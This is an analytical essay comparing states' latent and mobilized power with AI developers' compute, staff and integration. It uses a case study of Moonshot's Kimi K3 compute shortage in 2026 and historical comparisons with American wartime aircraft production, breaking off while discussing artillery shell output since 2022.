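# Latent and Mobilized AI Power: How Fast Followers Could Scale Up

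## What latent and mobilized power mean, for states and for AI developers

Latent power is the resources that a state or organization could convert into usable capacity but has not. Mobilized power is capacity that it has already built and staffed and can use at once. Scholars of international relations use the distinction to explain why some very rich countries have had small armies, and why poorer ones have sometimes outproduced them in war. It also applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A company can have a model nearly as good as the world's best and still lack the chips to run it for many customers or the engineers to improve it.

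The distinction matters for concerns about concentrated power. If AI comes to speed up AI research, the leading company or country could widen its lead. One possible restraint is a multipolar check, which exists when others have enough power to resist. The strength of that check depends on how much power the others have already mobilized and how fast they can mobilize the rest.

### Latent power among states

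The standard modern account is John Mearsheimer's *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Mearsheimer distinguishes latent power, the social and economic ingredients of military force, from military power, by which he mainly means an army and the air and naval forces that support it. The main ingredients of latent power are population and wealth. He measures it by wealth alone, because great wealth requires a large population but is not guaranteed by one. During the Cold War, for example, China and India each had more people than either superpower, but neither was a great power.

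Mearsheimer counts only "mobilizable wealth", the part of a state's wealth that its government could spend on military forces. Peasants eat much of what they grow, so a farming economy has little left over for weapons even when its total output is large. For 1816 to 1960, he measures mobilizable wealth with an index that gives equal weight to iron and steel production and to energy consumption. For later years, he uses gross national product.

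States convert this wealth into military power at different rates because, Mearsheimer argues, they spend different shares of it on their forces, spend it with different efficiency, and buy different kinds of force. Britain is his example of a low share. Between 1840 and 1860 it held close to 70 percent of the industrial might of the European great powers, while France, its nearest rival, never held more than 16 percent. Yet the other powers never formed a coalition against Britain. It spent a smaller share of its wealth on defense than any of them, since a large army would have been hard to use across the English Channel and was not needed at home. Much of its defense spending went to the navy, which could not conquer territory on the continent.

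The war between Germany and the Soviet Union illustrates differences in efficiency. By 1942 Germany had an economic advantage of more than three to one, and it devoted a slightly larger share of national income to the war (63 percent against 61). The Soviet Union nevertheless built 24,446 tanks that year to Germany's 9,200, and 127,000 artillery pieces to 12,000. Relative to the size of its economy, it built about eight times as many tanks as Germany. The tank and artillery figures somewhat overstate the Soviet lead, which was only 1.3 to 1 in aircraft over the whole of 1941–45. Mearsheimer attributes the lead mainly to organization, because the Soviets had arranged their economy for mass production and the Germans had not. In his reading, American aid made up a small part of Soviet output.

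Mearsheimer says little about how long conversion takes, and the economist Klaus Knorr is more useful on that question. Knorr published *The War Potential of Nations* in 1956 and later summarized his ideas in an encyclopedia article, *Military Power Potential*. He defines a nation's military potential as its total ability to produce military power, including both the part that is mobilized at a given moment and the part that is not. Most earlier authors used "war potential" for the unmobilized part alone, which is close to what "latent power" means here.

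Knorr points out that mobilization takes time, and that resources add to a country's strength only if it gets the opportunity to mobilize them. In 1939 Germany produced only 20 percent of the volume of combat munitions that it produced in 1944, so an enemy able to finish the war in the first year would never have faced production at the 1944 level. The value of potential therefore depends largely on how quickly it can be converted, which in turn depends on how closely civilian resources resemble what the military needs. A mobilizing state gains more from men who already have military training and from factories whose ordinary products resemble weapons.

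Knorr also names three determinants of potential. Economic capacity is the supply of people and materials. Motivation is a society's willingness to give up other things for military strength. Administrative competence is how efficiently armed services, ministries and firms turn inputs into forces, including how quickly they make decisions. Only economic capacity can readily be measured, and Knorr thought even that could not be reduced to a single comparable total.

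Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, has still tried to improve the total. As Jennifer Lind explains in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), Beckley objects to gross indicators such as gross domestic product (GDP) because they leave out costs. A populous country may produce a great deal but use most of it to feed, police and protect its own people. Beckley wants to measure what remains. Nobody keeps accounts of that remainder over long periods, so he approximates it by multiplying GDP by GDP per person, which is the same as GDP squared divided by population.

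Beckley's measure gives a much lower score to a country that is large but not wealthy. Around 2000 the United States had 281 million people and China had 1.24 billion. If their GDPs had been equal, China's output per person would have been 23 percent of the American figure, and its score on Beckley's measure would also have been 23 percent of the American score.

Lind tested such measures against the list of great powers that historians accept for 1820 to 1990. GDP and Beckley's product both separated great powers from other countries fairly well. GDP per person alone did not, as Japan shows: before the Second World War it was poor by great-power standards but still mobilized a massive military. Lind also found that the median great power had only 27 percent of the leading state's GDP and 15 percent of its score on Beckley's product. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades,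 though its GDP peaked at about 44 percent of the American level. A rival evidently needs much less than parity to restrain a leader, but it must have converted its latent power into mobilized power. This is why Lind leaves present-day Japan and Germany off her list of great powers despite their economies.

Beckley now stresses conversion, saying in an April 2026 interview with Tufts Now, the university's news site, that the United States has "difficulty in translating its latent power advantages into mobilized hard assets". He attributes this partly to the country's own strengths, since wealth and distance from enemies leave Americans detached from foreign affairs. He also says the divide between prosperous cities and struggling rural areas feeds a polarization that makes large national projects hard to organize. In Knorr's terms, the United States has the economic capacity but is weak in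 motivation and administration.

### The same distinction for AI developers

In AI, the leader is the developer or state with the most capable systems, and a follower is any rival behind it. A follower's lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The research group Epoch AI regularly measures the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. In October 2026, its *Data Insights* reported a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

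These figures compare models but do not measure how much work a follower could do with its model. That depends on three things the follower must convert into mobilized power: compute, staff, and the integration of AI into real work.

| To be converted | Latent | Mobilized |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips that run other work, belong to other firms or wait for buildings and electricity, and money to buy more | Chips in working data centers that the developer can direct to its own models |
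| Staff | Capable researchers and engineers who work elsewhere or are still in training | A functioning team with access to the chips, the code and the data |
| Integration | Organizations that could use the model but do not, or have only tried it out | Organizations that rely on the model for daily work and have changed their procedures to suit it |

Compute means AI chips in working data centers, together with the power and networks to run them. Developers use it to make models (training) and to run them (inference). Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure,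 so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is convenient but rough, because peak speed does not reflect networking or software.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million H100e
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.0 million
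- SpaceXAI: 0.6 million

That totals about 6.1 million, with wide error margins, particularly for Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the world had around 20 million H100e by May 2026. The dates do not match exactly, but most of the world's AI chips were clearly not being used for the leading laboratories' work, and those chips are latent power for the laboratories.

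Some latent power lies within the developer's own company. Google rents out much of its compute or assigns it to other internal uses, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot draw on it. Britain was in a similar position in the 1850s, when it had great wealth but committed only a modest share of it to the contest. The same chips can also be mobilized for one purpose and latent for another. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and in an emergency it could presumably move some chips from serving customers to research.

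*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a country's AI power depends on how far its government or a company can gather scattered chips into one effort. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, barely 1 percent. In the paper's scenario, China has a fifth of America's compute but stays only three to six months behind because it concentrates most of its chips in a single national project. Nobody has yet shown that a state can merge its AI companies as smoothly as the scenario assumes.

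Staff convert to mobilized power differently. Knorr's remark about trained men applies here too. An engineer who has already helped run a large training effort is nearly mobilized, unlike a good physics graduate. Money helps to attract such engineers, and the leaders have more of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Mobilization includes both hiring people and the time they then need to become a team.

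Integration is the hardest of the three to observe. A hospital or ministry with access to a model has latent capacity. Staff mobilize it when they connect the model to their records, learn which of its answers to check, and hand over tasks they used to do themselves. The motivation and administrative competence that Knorr described matter more here than the supply of chips.

No common unit measures all three. Nicholas Kitchen, in *Methods of National Power Analysis* (2026), warns against combining different kinds of resources into one score, because most can be converted into one another only to a limited degree. If a developer has excellent researchers but few chips, averaging the two would hide the chip shortage.

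### Where the analogy is weak

Armies and factories take years to build, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied. A follower that downloads or steals the leader's weights reaches the leader's level of capability as soon as the transfer ends, which has no parallel in Mearsheimer's history.

Other kinds of copying are slower. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even a follower that immediately understood a rival's methods would have to train a new model, which Epoch AI notes might take three months, and the leader would keep making progress during that time. Followers can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Epoch tentatively judges that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not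 tenfold, which is the gap between the leading developers and many Chinese and open-weight ones.

Copying a model shortens one part of mobilization, the making of the model, but doesn't give the follower more chips, staff or users. Copying also helps the leader, which can load a better model onto every suitable chip it controls once the model is trained, whereas a state that designs a better tank has to build each one.

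The analogy is also weak because companies rent compute from each other on a scale that states have rarely matched with armies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A contract can turn one company's latent power into another's mobilized power without new construction, but the owner may later decline to renew it.

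### Matching models, unequal compute

*Chinese AI Will Match America's*, published by Lennart Heim in April 2025, applies these ideas to AI most directly. Heim, who then led work on compute at the research institute RAND, predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, and argued that this would be weak evidence about the balance of power between the countries.

Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with far fewer chips can therefore set aside enough for one excellent model. Heim compares it to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product but cannot make it in volume or try out many others. The shortage limits how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once, and how many people they can serve. If AI systems are thought of as remote employees,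 compute determines how many an economy can employ. Some of them would do AI research, so a gap in compute can also lead to a gap in the next generation of models.

Estimates of how much more compute the United States has than China range from five to ten times. Heim writes of "roughly 10 times". The chart in the version that RAND republished, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), gives the United States 77 percent of total compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six. The AI Futures Project uses five. One of Heim's inputs is also out of date. He cited estimates of smuggled chips in the tens of thousands, but a report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute.

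The argument still holds after the correction, which implies a Chinese total of about two million H100e. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Planned spending doesn't suggest the gap will close soon, either. According to the Brookings Institution, Alibaba intends to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan $650 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone.

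Heim's argument is weaker on its last step, from compute to use. He says only that the true measure of leadership "might" lie in deployment and integration. Compute sets an upper limit on how much AI an economy can run, but it does not ensure that hospitals, factories and ministries will use AI well. The German war economy of 1942 illustrates the risk of inferring output from resources.

### Mobilization time and takeoff time

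A follower's latent power restrains a leader only if the follower can convert it soon enough. Mobilization time runs from the decision to convert latent power until the new capacity works. For an AI developer, all three conversions have to succeed. Mobilization takes as long as the slowest conversion if they run in parallel, but the times add up if one has to wait for another, as when a ministry cannot adopt a model until there are chips to serve it.

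The relevant deadline is set by takeoff time, the length of the period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capability rises far faster than before. An estimate of takeoff time needs a stated starting capability and a stated end, because estimates that appear to conflict often measure different periods. During a takeoff, the leader's advantage comes from running more copies of better models on its own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this effect as perhaps noticeable already but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

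Suppose a takeoff lasts T months, a follower needs D months to notice it and decide to act, and mobilization takes M months. The follower's new capacity arrives before the takeoff ends only if D + M is less than T. By Lind's figures, the follower would not have to equal the leader for that capacity to matter. But her evidence concerns states, and a leader in a takeoff may be gaining faster than any great power ever did.

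Knorr considered a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Both world wars lasted long enough for the side with more resources to mobilize them. A nuclear war might be decided in days, before either side could mobilize, so the forces that counted were those that existed at the start. Knorr concluded that potential still mattered because it determined what a country could build in peacetime. A sufficiently short AI takeoff would likewise leave followers no time to mobilize, so they would have to rely on what they had already built.

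## Kimi K3 in July 2026: a near-frontier model without the chips to serve it

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with about 300 employees, released its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026 (July 16 in the United States). K3 came close to the best American models. Two days later, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions because its chips were running near capacity. Moonshot lagged very little in capability but had far too little mobilized compute to meet demand.

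### The launch and the pause

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its index of overall capability, with 57 points against 60 and 59 for the two leaders. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027. K3 was also cheaper than its American rivals. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (fragments of words), while Fable cost $50.

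On the evening of July 19, Moonshot announced that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and were approaching the limit of its hardware. The company paused new consumer subscriptions. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the company as committing "all available computing resources" to existing subscribers. Moonshot said it was expanding capacity at full speed and would open more places as new chips came online.

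American export controls are the main reason for the shortage, because they bar Chinese developers from buying the most advanced chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in the year that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May, but that money was latent power that it could not readily convert into chips.

Moonshot's exact mobilization time is unknown because it set no date for reopening subscriptions and it is unclear when they fully returned. An earlier shortage at DeepSeek, another Chinese company, gives a rough comparison. In early February 2025, DeepSeek stopped selling credits for its programming interface, through which other companies' software uses its models. The Star's *DeepSeek reopens AI model access as China rivalry heats up* (2025) reported that sales resumed after nearly three weeks, when the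 shortage had eased but DeepSeek's servers were still under strain.

Moonshot's difficulties lasted longer, and it was still rationing use more than three months after the pause began. On October 26 it apologized for limiting subscribers' use after the launch of an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and offered to restore a quarter of their monthly quota. Reuters' *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* (2026) linked the episode to a wider shortage of compute among Chinese laboratories, though some of the trouble came from Moonshot's own software, which had been using up quotas unnecessarily. Moonshot may also have added chips since July and still fallen short because demand grew faster than supply.

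### How many chips a model needs

A model's weights must be in the memory of the chips that run it. K3's published weights fill 1.56 terabytes (TB), as Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on the day of their release. The Nvidia H200, a chip widely used for AI, has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

1,560 GB ÷ 141 GB = 11.06

Storing the weights alone therefore takes 12 chips. H200 servers usually contain eight chips, so an operator would in practice use two servers, or 16 chips. Moonshot had already compressed the model a good deal. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so 1.56 TB works out to about 4.5 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, which has long been a common format, the weights would fill 5.6 TB and need 40 chips.

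K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token through a few specialized parts of the network and skips the others. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, 104 billion parameters are active for each token, less than 4 percent of the total. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the operator has to keep every part loaded in case the next token needs it.

One loaded copy can serve many people, because chips process requests in batches. Each session also needs memory of its own, however, in which the chips keep the results of processing the conversation so far. Two servers have 2,256 GB in total, which leaves 696 GB after the weights. Suppose that each active session needs 5 GB. (This is only an illustration, since the real figure varies with the length of the session and the design of the model.) Then:

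- One copy on 16 chips can hold about 139 sessions at once.
- 100,000 simultaneous sessions need 720 copies, or 11,520 chips.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, raise these numbers quickly. In a chat, the model works for a few seconds and the user then spends a minute reading the answer, but an agent keeps working and can start other agents. K3 can direct up to 300 subagents on one task. If each needed 5 GB, one user running all 300 would need three copies of the model, or 48 chips. One of Moonshot's remedies in October was to cut unnecessary calls to subagents.

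Agents also read a lot, which takes computation as well as memory. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or 208 billion for K3. Its maximum input is a million tokens, enough for a large codebase. Reading that much once would occupy an H200 for at least 105 seconds at its peak 8-bit speed, and real systems run well below peak.

Moonshot does not publish how many chips it has. Bloomberg reported at the end of July that Alibaba's cloud division had given Moonshot access to 20,000 H200s, which Alibaba denied. On the assumptions above, 20,000 chips could run 1,250 copies of K3 and serve about 174,000 simultaneous sessions if Moonshot used none of them for research. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would amount to 20,000 H100e, a little over 1 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Moonshot fits well with Heim's analogy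 of a manufacturer that can make a flagship product but has too few production lines to make it in volume.

### Using other companies' chips

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, had argued beforehand that a company short of chips has good reason to publish its weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own hardware and offer it to their own customers. Chan told Scientific American that "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for. The developer gains influence even among users it cannot serve itself, and can still sell its own subscriptions.

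The first results supported Chan. On the day of the release, Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to a model's hosts. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot. DIGITIMES reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) that, within China, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's Ascend chips supported K3 from the first day. This was the easiest form of mobilization, because the hosts had ten days' notice and only had to load a new model onto chips that were already running.

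Chan was explaining a commercial strategy, and it seems sound, but it is a weaker guide to who would hold power in a crisis. The hosts decide whose requests to serve, how many chips to give K3 and whether to keep offering it. Moonshot cannot order them to run its research agents or train its next model, and would have to rent their chips like any other customer to do either.

Moonshot keeps some legal control over K3. If a company sells access to models and its revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, K3's license requires it to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could refuse to sign, but a host that already has the weights would still be able to run them, and Moonshot would have to go to court to stop it.

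Governments have more leverage. American officials had considered cutting off American access to Chinese models, according to an Axios report cited in Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026). A ban would immediately stop American hosts from serving K3, and would probably put many of the world's largest data centers off limits to it. Copies elsewhere would remain, so a European company with its own chips could keep using K3 even if Moonshot and the American and Chinese governments objected, unless its own authorities intervened.

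Open weights therefore help a follower most when it has chips but no comparable model. Such a follower can reach K3's level within days, and nobody can take the weights back. That could strengthen a multipolar check, since many data center owners would hold a capable model that the leader does not control. Open weights add much less to the power of Moonshot, which already had the model and needed chips. China as a state can depend only on the computing capacity inside its borders, which is far smaller than America's and already in use for other work.

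### Renting chips under export controls

Moonshot has also reportedly tried to rent chips it could control itself, seeking access in early November 2026 to Nvidia chips in European data centers. Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* that Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference but had also asked about training clusters. Hess (2026) pointed out in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that American law did not then restrict cloud companies from selling compute to Chinese customers.

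That changed later in the month, when the United States announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. A decision in Washington was enough to end the deal, even though the chips were outside the United States and China. A follower that counts rented foreign compute as mobilized power could lose it when it needs it most.

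Chips inside China are safer from such a rule but harder to obtain. Bloomberg saw financing documents for an August deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which American companies may not sell to China without a license. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) gives the price as $64.8 million, or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly four and a half times the American rate. The servers' owner, which described itself as a drone distributor, had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells liquor. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner.

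If the documents are accurate, Moonshot was paying a very high price for little computing power. Servers of this kind normally hold eight chips, so the 32 in the deal would have held 256, equal to well under a thousand H100e. Each server has enough memory for one copy of K3, and 32 copies could have met little of the demand in July. Smugglers have brought far more chips into China overall, but a supply that arrives through drone distributors and liquor merchants is hard to expand quickly.

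### How far behind the followers are

The gap between open-weight and closed models remains small. Using Artificial Analysis scores, Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's October estimate for open-weight models in cybersecurity was six to seven months, about twice Kimi's overall lag, so an average across many tests can understate the lag in a field that matters greatly in a conflict.

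Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that the leaders have built but not released. If OpenAI or Anthropic uses a stronger model internally for several months before releasing it, a follower's true lag is longer by about that much. In a takeoff, the lag behind the internal model is what matters, because the leaders would use that model for AI research.

Followers may also depend on the leaders for part of their progress. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling its models without permission. To the extent that distillation explains K3's strength, a three-month lag lasts only while the leaders keep selling access to their best models. A leader that expected a takeoff might stop selling access, and its followers would then have to make the same advances with their own researchers and chips.

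A follower's lag in months does not measure how many copies of its model it can run. In July 2026, about two days of consumer demand brought Moonshot close to the limit of what it could run.

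## American industry in the Second World War and shell production since 2022

Moonshot could not expand quickly in 2026 because it could not get enough chips. In 1940 the United States had most of what it needed to build a large air force, including idle workers, a large car industry and good aircraft designs. Even so, its production of military aircraft took nearly four years to peak. American production of artillery shells has grown far more slowly since 2022, despite urgent demand and generous funding.

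### Aircraft output, 1940 to 1944

*Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official Army Air Forces statistics, gives the number of military aircraft that factories delivered each year. The totals include some Canadian production that the United States financed.

| Year | All military aircraft | Heavy bombers | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 61 | 2,731 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 318 | 9,376 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2,615 | 17,632 |
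| 1943 | 85,433 | 9,524 | 19,942 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 15,173 | 7,578 |

Monthly aircraft deliveries rose from 255 in January 1940 to a peak of 9,086 in March 1944. These counts understate the growth, because almost half of the early planes were trainers and the later ones were much larger. By weight, output in 1944 was 45 times that of 1940, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the air force's official history.

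President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940. William Knudsen, an industrialist who helped run the program, warned that they would take two and a half years, according to another chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. He was nearly right. In August 1942, 27 months after Roosevelt's call, factories delivered the 50,000th plane since June 1940. Output also first exceeded a rate of 50,000 a year that month.

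Little of the American mobilization happened before the United States entered the war. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, notes that only one in twelve of the American aircraft produced for the war had been built when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Barely 5 percent of real defense spending for 1940–45 had occurred by then. Economic mobilization as a whole peaked in November 1943.

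### How the conversion worked

Planning on paper contributed little. Before the war, army officials had surveyed about 20,000 factories and earmarked roughly half for particular munitions. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, explains that the surveys went out of date quickly and assumed far too small a program, and that the law required competitive bidding, so the Air Corps (the army's air arm) could not simply place orders with the factories it had picked. The War Department had asked since 1927 for money to place "educational orders", small contracts that would let a company practice making an unfamiliar weapon, but Congress did not authorize them until June 1938.

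Britain and France started the real expansion. They ordered more than 1,500 American planes between spring 1938 and September 1939, and about 6,000 combat planes in April and May 1940 alone. By February 1941 they had also committed $123 million to enlarge factories and speed up production, and their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. The official historians thought this brought peak production forward by as much as a year. The Air Corps accepted later deliveries of its own planes because it judged the extra factory capacity worth the wait.

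A dispute over profits and taxes then delayed the American government's own program through the summer of 1940. On June 28, Congress cut the permitted profit on military aircraft from 12 percent of cost to 8, and manufacturers refused to sign contracts. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax over five years instead of 16 to 20, because a short emergency would leave them with buildings they could not use. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. Congress met the manufacturers' main demands in early October, nearly five months after Roosevelt's call. Many companies and banks still would not risk their own money, so the government usually built the factories and leased them to private companies. It provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

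The first physical bottleneck was machine tools, the lathes, presses and other machines that factories need to shape metal. Tools, fixtures and materials for the new aircraft plants cost more than the buildings. In August 1940 the War Department let manufacturers buy this equipment before they had signed their main contracts, so some construction could start during the negotiations. According to Field, machine tools were almost the only goods rationed at the time of Pearl Harbor. By the middle of 1943 the country had a substantial surplus of machine tools.

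New factories took much longer. The head of the Air Corps recommended government bomber plants in September 1940, Roosevelt approved them in November, and companies signed contracts for four of them in February and March 1941. In December 1942 all four were still running at a fifth of capacity or less and were not due to reach full operation until late 1943. The decision took about six months, and building the plants and bringing them to full operation took about two and a half years. Production in the first year of the war came mainly from older factories, which their owners had enlarged.

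Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan was slow to start producing B-24 bombers, even though Consolidated had already designed the aircraft and Ford knew more about mass production than any aircraft maker. Car-making methods were hard to adapt to aircraft, and Ford delivered only 24 complete B-24s in 1942. Deliveries rose to 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. A country that copies a rival's chip design faces the same kind of delay, unlike an AI developer that copies a rival's weights.

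Construction sped up once the country was at war. The air force ordered builders to work around the clock and paid the extra cost. The government contracted for Republic Aviation's Indiana factory after Pearl Harbor, and the factory delivered ten P-47 fighters before the end of 1942 and 1,131 in 1943.

Planes and materials also had to be allocated. According to figures in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the British, the Air Corps and the navy together wanted about 43,500 planes in the summer of 1940, from an industry that could make at most 15,000 a year. Materials became scarce more gradually. During 1941 the scarcity helped the conversion to war production, because small firms that had avoided military work found that a subcontract for aircraft parts made it easier to get supplies. In 1942 shortages spread through the economy. Field describes manufacturers hoarding materials and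 production lines stopping and starting as supplies ran out.

The last step was learning by doing, in which workers and managers get faster at a task by repeating it. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labor for each B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. During that year the number of B-17s it had built since 1940 rose from 1,456 to 3,796, or about 1.4 doublings:

log₂(3,796 ÷ 1,456) ≈ 1.38

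(18,600 ÷ 35,400)^(1 ÷ 1.38) ≈ 0.63

Labor per plane therefore fell by about 37 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. The same calculation gives about 30 percent for the B-24 in San Diego and 27 percent for the P-47 at Republic's older plant in New York. Repetition was only part of the cause, since factories were also installing moving assembly lines and better tools.

Assembly lines need a stable design, but pilots kept asking for more armor, fuel and guns. The air force therefore let factories build a standard model, and it set up 28 modification centers to alter the finished planes. These centers employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

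Companies found it harder to add managers than machines. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 at the end of 1943. According to a study quoted in *The Production Record*, one of the main limits on the speed of the expansion was the time needed to expand management and turn the new managers into effective teams.

### Liberty ships and synthetic rubber

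Liberty ships were cargo ships that many American yards built to one standard design. US Maritime Commission figures, printed in the New Zealand newspaper Nelson Evening Mail's *More Liberty Ships* (1942), show that the average building time fell from 241.3 days in January 1942 to 71.1 days in September. The original contracts had assumed 105 days. Northern Advocate's *Shipbuilding Record* (1942) reports an average of 56 days in November, when yards delivered 68 ships. Building time had fallen by more than three-quarters in ten months. Cost may not have fallen as far, because a yard can finish a ship sooner by putting more people to work on it.

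The need for synthetic rubber was more desperate. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber by April 1942, a danger many people had foreseen. American output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944.

The chemistry of synthetic rubber was already well known. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, recalls that the author's father made the first American synthetic rubber tire in 1934, from neoprene. The government mainly chose styrene-butadiene instead, which German chemists had developed in the late 1920s and licensed to Standard Oil of New Jersey. Even with a proven material, the country was short of rubber while the plants were being built, and the shortage hurt industrial productivity and the armed forces.

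### Whether the conversion was efficient

The usual story presents all this as a production miracle. Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, argues that American manufacturing actually became less productive. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023), the measure is total factor productivity, which compares output with the labor and capital used to produce it:

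productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labor growth − 0.3 × capital growth

On this measure, productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. It fell faster during the war itself, by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, though Field considers the wartime figures less certain because the government controlled prices and products kept changing.

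Field attributes the fall mainly to sudden changes in what factories made. Rockoff, who largely accepts the argument, cites Ford's replacement of the Model T with the Model A in 1927. The company had to retool completely, and its output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 the next year. Something similar happened across the whole economy in 1942.

Field uses a hypothetical factory to explain how productivity could fall even as the hours needed to build each plane also fell. The factory builds B-24s at a falling cost, stops to install new tools, and then starts on the larger B-29. The first B-29s are very expensive, but their cost then falls too. Productivity rises during each production run, yet the factory may be no more productive at the end than at the beginning. The result depends on how many B-24s one B-29 was worth. B-29s cost about three times as much on average, but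 they flew farther and carried more. Only the government bought them, so there is no market price for measuring how much of the extra cost reflected higher quality.

Some economists, including Robert Gordon, remain unconvinced. The most direct evidence against their view comes from *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024), which uses archival records of individual aircraft production lines. The paper isolates the effect of government orders by using shifts in demand between aircraft with different strategic roles. Productivity rose when orders rose, mainly in plants already short of capacity, where managers improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism.

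Both findings could be correct, because Ilzetzki measures planes of a given type coming off a line, while Field's totals cover all of manufacturing, including factories that had stopped to retool or were waiting for materials.

The dispute is more about the cost of the conversion than its speed. The aircraft industry's workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold between 1940 and 1944, which would have raised output by weight about sixteenfold even without any gain in output per worker. Higher output per worker accounted for the rest of the 45-fold increase. Rockoff concludes that the United States "converted its economy through hard work and spending lots of money", and that it could do something similar again.

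### Artillery shells since 2022

Shell production has given little support to that optimism so far. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army was making about 14,000 shells a month for 155-millimeter howitzers, the NATO standard. Ukraine was firing about 8,000 a day, according to Task & Purpose, so a month of American production would have lasted less than two days. The United States later sent more than 3 million 155-millimeter shells, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

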